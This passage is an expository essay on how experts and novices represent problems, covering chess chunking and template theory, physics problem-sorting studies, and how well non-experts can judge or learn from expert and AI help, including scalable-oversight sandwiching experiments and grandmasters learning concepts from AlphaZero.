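# Novice–expert differences in problem representation, and what an explanation can pass on

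## Problem representation and the position of an assisted novice

In the psychology of problem solving, a problem representation is the mental model that a solver builds from the problem's statement and their own prior knowledge. Two people can read the same statement and build different models, and the models differ most when one person has worked in the field for years and the other is new to it. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1960s in chess players, physicists and physicians. Their work bears on how well an untrained person can solve or judge a field's problems with someone else's help, and how much of the improvement remains when the help is gone.

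Suppose a householder finds a damp patch on a bedroom wall. The householder may see the problem as little more than a brown stain that a coat of paint might cover. A builder looking at the same wall notices that the patch is below a window on an outside wall, asks whether it grows after rain, and already suspects the seal around the window frame. Both could see the window, the wall and the weather, but the builder also knew how they were related.

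Gerace and Beatty (2005), in *Teaching vs. Learning*, describe a physics problem that works the same way. A ladder leans against a wall, with friction at the floor but none at the wall, and a man stands on one of the rungs. As he climbs, does the friction force at the foot of the ladder increase, decrease or stay the same?

A student might see the word "friction" and recall the textbook formula, which multiplies a coefficient of friction by the force with which the floor pushes up. That upward force equals the total weight wherever the man stands, so the student answers that the friction stays the same. This is wrong, because the formula gives the most friction the floor could supply before the ladder slips, and the question concerns how much it does supply. A physicist starts from the fact that the ladder is at rest. The forces on it must therefore cancel, and so must their turning effects,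 or torques. Only two forces act horizontally, the friction at the foot and the push of the wall at the top, so these two are equal. For a uniform ladder, taking torques about the foot then gives

f = g · cot θ · (m/2 + M · d/L)

where f is the friction force, g the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle between ladder and floor, m and L the ladder's mass and length, M the man's mass, and d the distance he has climbed along the ladder. Only d changes as he climbs, so the friction increases.

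Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, distinguished two levels at which a solver can read such a problem. Surface features are the objects in the problem, the physics terms that appear literally, and the physical arrangement. In the ladder problem, these include the ladder, the wall and the word "friction". The deep structure is the law that governs the solution, here the balance of forces and torques. Second-order features lie between the two. The solver has to infer them from the statement, as with the fact that nothing in the ladder problem is accelerating. Savelsbergh (2002) points out that the features that matter in physics are generally inferred, so a solver first needs an adequate representation of the problem. A solver with the wrong representation can do the algebra correctly and still get the wrong answer.

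### Working memory, long-term memory and schemas

A solver builds a representation in working memory, the store that keeps information available while a person is thinking with it. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. It also holds only a few items at a time, though psychologists still disagree about how many. George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan argued for three to five in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001).

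One common way to measure the limit is to show a person N coloured squares for a fraction of a second, remove them, then show them again with one marked and ask whether that square has changed colour. Someone who can hold k squares in mind answers correctly when the marked square is one of those k, and guesses otherwise. If H is the share of changes the person detects and C is the share of unchanged squares correctly called unchanged, the guesses cancel out when H and C are added, giving H + C = 1 + k/N, or k = N(H + C − 1). A person who scores 75 per cent on both measures with eight squares has a capacity of four.

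Tasks that allow a longer look tend to give figures nearer seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the two kinds of task and concluded that they draw on the same capacity. The estimates differed by about one unit, which they think people use to carry out the procedure of the squares task. The dispute matters less for the study of expertise than it might seem, because the ladder problem contains seven given facts (two masses, a length, an angle, a position, a rough floor and a smooth wall) before the solver considers any forces.

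But what counts as one item depends on what the person knows. The digits 149217891945 are twelve items to a reader who sees only digits, and three to a reader who sees the years 1492, 1789 and 1945. The years come from long-term memory, for which nobody has found a comparable limit. Psychologists use the term "chunk" for a familiar pattern that a person recognises as one unit.

A schema is a larger unit of stored knowledge that combines a category of problem with the knowledge needed to solve problems of that kind. According to Gerace (1992) in *Contributions from Cognitive Research to Mathematics and Science Education*, someone with a schema has also stored the signs that show when this knowledge is useful and the procedures for applying it. Recognition can come very early. Chi and colleagues give the example of an algebra problem that opens with the words "a river steamer". A student who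 has met the type may already expect a question about a current and the time the boat takes upstream and down. Similarly, a physicist who recognises the ladder as an equilibrium problem recalls both balance conditions at once, along with the habit of choosing a convenient point about which to take torques. A beginner has to find each of these separately and keep them all in mind.

### How researchers study a representation

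Researchers can't observe a representation directly, so they infer it from what people do. Most of the evidence on experts and novices comes from four methods.

In a recall study, participants see something briefly and then reproduce as much of it as they can from memory. Chess positions are the classic material, but Gerace describes a version that uses diagrams of electronic circuits, some real and some with the components arranged at random. The random diagrams serve as a control. Someone with a good general memory should do well on both kinds, while someone who has stored the patterns that occur in real circuits should have an advantage mainly on the real ones. The method can therefore detect stored patterns, but recall alone is not enough to establish whether people use those patterns to repair a circuit or choose a move.

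Sorting problems is closer to solving them, but still doesn't require a solution. Chi and colleagues typed physics problems on cards and asked people to group them by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper so that they couldn't work the problems out. Participants sorted the cards twice, as a check on consistency, and then explained their groups. The piles show which problems a person treats as alike, but not whether the person could solve them. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, accordingly treat sorting as only one of several proxies for expertise. The choice of cards also matters. If the problems with springs are also the only problems about energy, a pile of "spring problems" and a pile of "energy problems" contain the same cards, and only the sorter's explanation can show which feature the person used.

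A more direct approach is to ask people to think aloud while they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose that people who think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to at that moment. They can say a verbal thought as it is but have to translate an image into words first, and neither should change the thinking itself. Asking for reasons, or for something the person would not normally notice, is different because the speaker then has to observe or infer something extra. Later evidence largely supports this. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which plain thinking aloud left performance unchanged on average, while requests for explanations improved it, though the effect may vary with the task.

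The more serious difficulty, which Ericsson and Simon note, is that a mental process becomes automatic with repetition and its intermediate steps drop out of attention, so the person has little or nothing to report. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians' diagnoses, acknowledges the same gap. Thinking aloud is therefore likely to be least complete for the skills an expert has practised most. A novice's halting account of a problem may leave out less of the thinking behind it than an expert's fluent one.

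Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and in what order, without requiring them to describe it. This is useful because people report only some of their eye movements, and sometimes report movements they never made. *Before your very eyes* (Kok and Jarodzka, 2017) describes the method's limits. The tracker follows the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision, and misses whatever a person sees from the corner of the eye. Samples are often small because the work is slow. The main limit is that the recording doesn't show why a person looked at something. A student who looks for a long time at one line of a patient's record may think it important, or may not understand it. Kok and Jarodzka recommend starting from a theory that predicts particular eye movements, and collecting spoken reports and performance scores alongside the eye-tracking data.

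### Who counts as an expert

The words "expert" and "novice" have no fixed meaning in this research. In Chi and colleagues' first sorting study, the experts were eight advanced doctoral students and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Their next study included a physics professor and a fourth-year physics student whom they called an advanced novice. Mason and Singh compared three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each with graduate students, among others. In other studies, the novice may be a medical student or a layperson, and the expert a specialist with decades of practice.

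Some of this variation arises because universities have many more doctoral students than professors. The task also limits how inexperienced the novices can be. Anyone can look at a chessboard for five seconds, but someone who has never studied mechanics can hardly sort problems by how they would solve them. Researchers also have different questions, and studying the effect of one course requires different groups from studying the effect of a career. Gerace describes five stages, from the novice, who looks for a rule that fits, through the advanced novice, the competent solver and the proficient solver, to the expert, who relies on mature judgment. He concedes that the boundaries between these stages are arbitrary.

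The "novices" in physics research have often passed a physics course, so they know much more physics than most people. This affects how widely a finding applies, because help that works for them may do nothing for someone who has never heard of torque.

### Judging work one could not produce

That last person matters because developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people to judge the output, a method that depends on the judges being able to tell good work from bad. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Someone who could not have written a program or made a diagnosis must still decide whether to accept it, perhaps with an AI model's help. That person is an assisted novice,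 as is a student with a tutor or the householder with a builder on the telephone.

"Sandwiching" is an experimental design for studying this situation while experts can still check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to complete the task reliably with the model but without help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2022, in a simplified form in which participants answered multiple-choice questions after chatting with a model, and an answer key replaced the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the three roles, and its non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but can neither fully specify it nor reliably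 check it.

Whether someone counts as a "non-expert" in such a study depends on the model. Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each task because that person did so well alone that the model probably had little to add. They acknowledge that leaving such people out makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help fails.

People who do better with a model's help may have borrowed from it or learned from it. Borrowing means performing better while the help is present, whether or not the person learns anything, and learning means performing better on new problems after the help has gone. The householder on the telephone may find the cause of this damp patch and be no better at diagnosing the next one. In the 2022 experiment, participants answered all their assisted questions first and then a separate set without the model, so comparing the two sets measured borrowing.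 Anything they learned from the model would have raised their unassisted scores and made the help look smaller than it was. To measure learning, a researcher needs unassisted tests before and after the help, with new problems in the second test, and a comparison group that spent the same time without the help.

There is some reason to expect that novices who do well with help will not do as well alone. Gerace argues that students intent on getting an answer have little attention left for noticing the patterns that would help them next time. It is less clear whether this matters for oversight, since a judge who always has the helper at hand may never need to work alone. But the judge also has to notice when the helper is wrong, which presumably takes some understanding of the problem that did not come from the helper.

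The ladder problem illustrates four forms of help. A physicist could give an explanation, telling the novice that the ladder is at rest, so the torques balance, so the friction must grow as the man climbs. The physicist could instead give a rule, "the higher the climber, the greater the friction", which the novice can apply without knowing why it holds. In guided analysis, the novice does more of the work, answering a fixed series of questions in the order an expert would take them (is anything accelerating, which forces act, about which point should one take torques?). The slowest form is examples with practice, in which the novice studies solved problems about ladders, shelves and cranes, then attempts unsolved ones until he or she begins to recognize equilibrium problems unprompted.

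## Chunks: how chess players take in a position

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large difference in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they were good at coming up with the right moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

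De Groot's weaker players were still fairly good, so he could have missed a difference that appears only between masters and beginners. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of an AI model that imitates human play, cites research by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) in which people planned further ahead as they became more expert at a game simpler than chess. But planning further ahead can't explain how quickly masters find good moves. Within a few seconds, De Groot's strongest players understood the main features of a position and had often seen a reasonable move.

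De Groot also gave his players a memory test. He showed them a position from a game they did not know, removed it after a few seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces on the right squares after looking for two to five seconds. The weakest player, roughly an American class A player (a strong club player two grades below master), barely reached 50 per cent.

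### A master, a club player and a beginner

William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated the memory test with a master, a class A player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory with no time limit. The middle-game positions came from published games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. The scores were closer for endgame positions, which have fewer pieces and less structure, at about eight, seven and four.

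Chase and Simon also made random positions by shuffling the pieces from real positions around the board. The master did no better than the other two players on these, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage must therefore have come from knowing the arrangements that occur in real games.

The master placed 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters typically placed. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was responsible, since several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not being able to get the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, the class A player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine, but recalled those positions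 hardly any better than the other five (83 per cent against 79), so remembering particular games doesn't explain the result. The master seems to rely instead on knowledge of smaller patterns that turn up in many games.

To find where one pattern ended and the next began, Chase and Simon used a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view on a neighbouring board and could look at it as often as they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one pattern per glance. Video recordings showed that when players placed several pieces after a single glance, they nearly always left less than two seconds between one piece and the next. When they looked back at the original between two pieces, the gap was longer, averaging 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon then applied a two-second cut-off to the memory task, counting successive pieces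 as part of the same chunk if the player placed them less than two seconds apart.

They tested the cut-off by checking whether one of two consecutive pieces attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they were of the same colour and kind. Adjacent pieces of the same colour and kind, one defending the other, are almost always pawns in a chain. Such pairs made up 18 per cent of the pairs with a short pause between them, under 3 per cent of those with a long pause, and 1.6 per cent of all possible pairs on the boards. The pauses therefore seem to mark real boundaries between chunks. Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 in the middle-game and puzzle positions, 47 contained a chain of pawns, and many of the rest were castled kings or pieces still on the back row.

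Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's chunks being larger. The master's first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.7 and 5.3. The master may have grouped chunks into something larger, or some of the extra chunks may have been good guesses, since de Groot had found that a person could get over 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position.

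### From a pattern to a move

Chase and Simon's explanation, now known as chunking theory, covers both choosing and remembering moves. Suppose White's king has castled and stands on g1, near the corner, behind unmoved pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A master playing Black glances at that part of the board.

The master's long-term memory contains many patterns like this one, indexed by what the theory calls a discrimination net. This is a branching series of tests on what the player sees, like the questions in a guide for identifying birds. One test might identify a piece and its square, and the next might check whether there is a pawn in front of it. Each result leads to another test, until the player reaches a stored pattern. Gobet gives the theory's estimate as about ten milliseconds per test, so dozens of tests take less than a second.

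The master then stores a label for the pattern in short-term memory. The label takes up one place but stands for four pieces, and the master can use it to retrieve them from long-term memory when rebuilding the board. Chase and Simon estimated that recognising a chunk and storing its label takes about two seconds, and that retrieving each piece then takes a few tenths of a second.

The pattern also brings a move to mind. White's own pawns block the king's escape, so if a black rook or queen can safely reach White's back row, it may give checkmate. The master thinks of this move on recognising the pattern, and only then calculates whether White has a defence, which is how a master can consider better moves without considering more of them. A beginner can see the same king and pawns, and may even know the rule for this checkmate, but has to search to discover that it applies here.

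Players recall mirror-image positions less well than the originals, which suggests that a chunk is a pattern on particular squares. If so, players need separate chunks for a king castled on each side of the board, and another for a king whose h-pawn has moved one square, so the number of chunks grows quickly.

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated how many chunks a master knows in 1973, using a computer program that recalled positions by matching them against a stock of patterns. The program did better than a class A player and worse than a master. They extrapolated from its results that a master-level memory would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and 50,000 became the figure people usually quote. Simon and Chase pointed out that this is about the number of words a competent English speaker knows. The figure is an estimate of what a program would need to match human recall, and nobody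 has counted the chunks in a real player's memory.

### Templates

Chunking theory had trouble explaining how well players recall a position after an interruption. According to the theory, creating a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. A player who sees a position for five seconds should therefore have only a few labels in short-term memory, and a second task before recall should push them out. In several experiments, the second task hardly reduced recall. Players also described positions in more general terms than Chase and Simon's small clusters would suggest, naming an opening or a plan.

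Gobet and Simon proposed template theory in 1996 to deal with these problems. A template begins as a chunk that the player meets very often. It develops a fixed core of pieces that are nearly always in the same place, and slots for the parts that vary. A player who knows an opening well might have a template with a core of a dozen pawns and pieces, and slots for whether White has castled and where one of the bishops has gone. Filling a slot is quick because the structure around it already exists, so a player can store much of a position in long-term memory within five seconds. The template is also linked to plausible moves and to other templates.

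Under the original theory, players recalling a position should hold about seven chunks of no more than four or five pieces. Template theory implies about three chunks, and a master's largest could contain more than 15 pieces. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested these predictions with four masters, four intermediate players and four novices. They suspected that the hand had affected the 1973 results, since a player who can pick up only a few pieces at once has to pause for more, and the pause looks like the end of a chunk. They therefore had each player do the task both on a physical board and on a computer, where the player placed each piece with a mouse.

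In real positions, the masters' largest chunk was typically about 15 pieces on the computer and seven or eight on the physical board. Players recalled fewer than three chunks on the computer, while the stronger ones recalled up to 4.8 on the physical board. This supports template theory and suggests that Chase and Simon counted too many chunks and made them too small. Chase and Simon's master was also out of practice. Four masters is a small group, but the difference between the two displays was large, and an earlier computer study by Gobet and Simon found chunks of similar size.

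### Testing the theories on random positions

Other researchers doubted that small patterns were the basis of the master's skill. Dennis Holding argued in the 1980s that masters search ahead and evaluate positions better, with help from general knowledge of the game. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, along with cues for retrieving it, so short-term memory limits them much less. They called this long-term working memory. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that experts perceive a situation as a whole, without breaking it into parts.

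Random positions can help to separate these accounts. A shuffled board has no opening, no plan and no meaningful whole, so general knowledge and holistic perception should give a master no advantage. But a few small chunks still appear by chance, such as two pawns side by side or one rook behind another. Someone who knows 50,000 patterns will notice more of these than someone who knows 500, and should do slightly better.

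When Gobet and Simon pooled 13 chess studies in 1996, they found that stronger players had a small advantage in recalling random positions. The 1973 experiment had found no such advantage, and for years that was one of the best-known findings about chess memory. But each of its three players had recalled only four random positions, far too few to detect a small effect. Gobet and Clarkson's scores give an idea of the effect's size. On real positions, masters placed 70 per cent of the pieces correctly, intermediate players 45 per cent and novices 17 per cent. On random positions, the figures were 22, 17 and 14 per cent, a difference that could have arisen by chance with so few players.

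In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for the same effect outside chess. Their material included shuffled lines of computer code, shuffled notes on a stave and unstructured bridge hands. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 samples. In the 28 samples with enough data, covering 903 people, the correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41. Small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29, still clearly above zero. For games alone, the uncorrected correlation was 0.42.

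This is good evidence against any theory in which experts use only general knowledge or perceive only wholes, but much weaker evidence that small chunks are the main part of expertise. A correlation of 0.41 means that expertise accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in recall, and one of 0.29 about 8 per cent. Most of the master's advantage disappears when the pieces are shuffled, so it must depend on something larger than the patterns that survive. That could be templates or the general knowledge that Holding had in mind, and the meta-analysis can't show how much each contributes. Sala and Gobet conclude only that experts rely partly on small structures.

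Long-term working memory is harder to test in this way, because Ericsson and Kintsch also allow for stored patterns and don't say how large or numerous they are. Gobet and Clarkson argue that a firm limit of about three chunks is evidence against the theory, since experts who can store information directly in long-term memory should not have one. That seems right, but template theory also includes rapid storage in long-term memory, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Gobet helped devise template theory and was an author of all these comparisons, so tests by someone with no stake in it would carry more weight.

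### How long 50,000 chunks take to learn

The theory includes an estimate of how long it takes to learn one chunk, about eight to ten seconds, so one can calculate a minimum time for learning all of them:

50,000 × 8 seconds = 400,000 seconds ≈ 111 hours

50,000 × 10 seconds = 500,000 seconds ≈ 139 hours

At 40 hours a week, someone who forgot nothing would finish in under a month, but Simon and Chase thought that at least ten years of study and practice were necessary. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed players in Argentina in 2007 and found that masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average to reach that level, and the fastest about 3,000. The average is roughly 80 to 100 times the calculated minimum. Even 100,000 chunks at ten seconds each would take only 278 hours, so a mistake in the number of chunks isn't enough to explain the gap.

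Forgetting must be part of the explanation. The calculation assumes that a player who studies a pattern once will remember it for life, but most people need to see something several times. Players also meet patterns in games rather than on a list, so most of what they see is already familiar, and a new pattern may not come up again for months. At 11,000 hours for 50,000 chunks, a future master acquires one lasting chunk about every 13 minutes.

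Players also build larger chunks from smaller ones, which takes several steps. A pattern is of little use until the player has connected it with a good move, which can mean seeing it in several games and finding out what works. Players spend many more hours calculating variations, memorising openings and playing long games, which may improve their chess without adding many new patterns. The figures don't show how much each of these contributes.

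Even the unrealistic minimum is discouraging for someone who wants to teach chess by explaining it. A good teacher might reduce the 11,000 hours by choosing better examples and pointing out which move goes with which pattern. But the pupil would still have to learn the patterns, and saying a sentence about a pattern takes about as long as storing the pattern in memory. An explanation is more likely to help when it draws on patterns the pupil already knows.

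### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that Google DeepMind trained to play chess by having it play against itself, without human games, until it was much stronger than any person. It cannot explain anything in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) asked whether AlphaZero had acquired concepts that human players lack, and whether strong players could learn them.

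AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a concept as a second list of numbers, v, that distinguishes the line of play the program chose from a line it considered and rejected. They multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results, written v·z, and required this sum to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one, at every move t:

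minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for all t

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from the rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero, so the concept contains as little as possible beyond what the choice requires. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The method produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same best move as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from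 human games, which removed 27 per cent of the rest.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without help. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

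| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, Black pushed a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop went back to e3. The detour was useful because the pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and had the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved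 none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The final puzzles were new and the grandmasters solved them alone, so the improvement looks like learning rather than copying the program. But there was no control group, so it isn't clear what they learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. After watching AlphaZero reject one natural move after another, the grandmasters may also have started to look for strange moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players at this level because they look for unusual ideas anyway.

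A second group of grandmasters could have studied the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero moves, then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with their AI pupil, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. They did not make it with people, presumably because there are so few world champions. They report that the grandmasters' average gain, 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, was statistically significant. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation, but the gain could still have come from a general hint.

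The grandmasters also learned from examples, since nobody explained the ideas to them. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move in words and admitted that their description might not capture it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If AlphaZero is similar, chess players may have no words for some of what makes it strong.

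### Why beginners might not learn the same way

The grandmasters in this study already knew nearly everything the examples required, so their results don't show that people in general can learn a superhuman program's concepts from a dozen examples. They knew what a pawn on h6 does to a king's safety and how unusual it is to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Only the combination was new to them. A beginner sees the same position as 25 or 30 separate pieces, and four solutions by AlphaZero as four unrelated sequences of moves, because he lacks the chunks he would need to notice what the solutions have in common.

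Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could acquire such concepts. They say other players may need a different kind of teaching. For their AI pupil, they used a partly trained version of AlphaZero rather than a beginner, because they considered chess too complex to learn from the examples alone.

Players at different levels need help with different things. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a program that occasionally suggests moves during human games. Its suggestions to weaker players often came when the opponent's king was exposed. There was no such pattern for stronger players, perhaps because they already know how to finish off an exposed king.

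Evidence from Go also comes from people who were already experts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that professional players improved after superhuman Go programs arrived, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. These players could study the programs' games for years, so their progress is weak evidence of what a novice could learn from an explanation in an afternoon.

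Beginners can learn something from a short explanation if the idea is small enough. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave chess puzzles to online workers who knew the rules of the game. The puzzles involved two basic tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). During practice, everyone who made a wrong move saw the right one. One group saw nothing more, a second also got an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved new puzzles without help, scoring higher for using fewer moves and less time.

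The group with empty explanations did best in practice, averaging 0.130, but dropped to 0.102 in the test. The group with informative explanations went from 0.126 to 0.129. Its test score was statistically significantly higher than that of the group with empty explanations, but not than that of the group with no explanation, which averaged 0.110. All three groups had read a page describing the two tactics before they started, so the experiment measured only what the later explanations added. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the test attempts because people had not finished them, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. The benefit of explaining a fork was hard to detect, even though a fork involves only three pieces and can be described in a sentence.

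Language models can produce any number of explanations for chess moves, but the explanations are often superficial. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), Press and Golubev showed eight models several positions that followed from a good move and several that followed from a weaker one, and asked them to propose features that separated the two groups. They then checked each feature against positions the model had not seen, including some that closely resembled the good ones but in which the advantage had gone. A score of 1 meant that the feature classified every position correctly. When asked directly, the models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, proposed that each side had a queen and at least one rook, which is a surface feature, like the presence of springs in a physics problem. This was true of the good positions it had seen, but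 also of all the similar ones in which the advantage had gone.

Press and Golubev's own method first has a model search 200,000 positions for features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. The method then selects from these features to explain a particular move. It raised the averages to between 0.17 and 0.30. Fifteen titled players preferred its explanations about 60 per cent of the time, though with so few players the true figure could be as low as 50 per cent. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a single system that plays at grandmaster level and explains its moves in words, and assesses the explanations for accuracy, supporting detail and coherence.

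Neither study tested whether people who read the explanations went on to play better. *StudentSim* (2026) had strong players rate an AI chess tutor's replies and also left the question of whether learners improve for later. Strong players can judge whether an explanation is correct, but they already have the chunks that make it easy to follow. Learners' ratings may be no better as a guide. In Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, people who had read "This move is the most advantageous" were about as satisfied as those who had learned what a fork was, and rated the explanations about as highly.

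## How physics experts and novices sort problems

Chess players can see the patterns they need on the board, but physicists often can't tell from a problem's appearance which law it needs, because similar-looking problems may need different laws and different-looking ones may need the same law. In 1981 Chi and colleagues published four studies of how people deal with this, in a paper that had more than 3,000 citations by 2012. Its best-known conclusion is that novices group problems by surface features and experts group them by deep structure. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing such a clean contrast.

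### Ramps and springs, or forces and energy

The first study used 24 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard university textbook by David Halliday and Robert Resnick, with three problems from each of eight chapters. Eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates sorted the problems, and in some ways their results were similar. The doctoral students made 8.4 piles on average and the undergraduates made 8.6. The four largest piles held 80 per cent of the problems for the doctoral students and 74 per cent for the undergraduates. The doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

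The undergraduates and doctoral students grouped different problems together. Seven of the eight undergraduates put a problem about a block sliding on a ramp with another problem about a block on a ramp. Six of the eight doctoral students put the first problem with one about a block that a compressed spring pushes across a table. In both of these problems, friction takes energy from a moving block, and the doctoral students explained the grouping by naming conservation of energy or the link between work and energy.

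The undergraduates did more than match words. All eight grouped a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, so they had recognised that both involved the same kind of object, but they did not infer which physical law applied.

The names of the piles show the same difference. Of the 20 names that more than one person in a group used, the two groups shared only five (angular motion, momentum, work, centre of mass and springs). The doctoral students' four main categories were Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), energy, momentum and angular motion, which covered 61 per cent of their cards. The undergraduates' were angular motion, springs, inclined planes, and velocity and acceleration, which covered 43 per cent of theirs.

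Chi and colleagues considered two accounts of how classifying a problem is related to representing it. In the first, people build a representation of the problem before they classify it. An expert would have to replace the block and the ramp with forces and energies before sorting the card, which could explain why the doctoral students were slower. In the second, people quickly guess the category and use what they know about it to fill in the rest of the representation. Chi and colleagues preferred the second account, partly because people could classify a problem within 45 seconds, including reading time. Their fourth study gave them better evidence for it.

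### Problems that look the same

A textbook doesn't pair its objects and laws evenly, so for the second study Chi and colleagues assembled 20 problems in which the same object could appear with different laws. Two of these problems describe the same scene, in which a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. One problem is to find the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law. The other is to find the man's speed when he reaches the ground, which conservation of energy gives more directly.

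Chi and colleagues described how four people sorted physics problems into piles. A novice who had taken one mechanics course put two force problems and two energy problems together because there was "always a block of some mass hanging down". He called one pile "Conservation of Energy", but its two problems mentioned energy only in their stories and were mainly about momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' own classification on all but one problem, though he had already spent a lot of time thinking about how to solve them. A doctoral student also sorted by physical law but disagreed with the researchers about four problems. The fourth person, a final-year undergraduate, was somewhere in between. He recognised force problems but made separate piles for those with pulleys, springs and ramps.

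It isn't always obvious which classification is correct. The man's speed on landing also follows from Newton's second law, if one first works out his acceleration:

a = g · (M₁ − M₂)/(M₁ + M₂), and then v² = 2 · a · X

where M₁ and M₂ are the masses of the man and the block, X is the height he descends, and v is his speed at the bottom. Chi and colleagues classified such problems by the method that their assistant, an engineering student, considered simplest or most elegant. When Mason and Singh discussed this with physics professors, many of them thought that any correct method should count as expert. Someone who disagrees with the answer key may therefore simply prefer another solution.

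### What a category brings to mind

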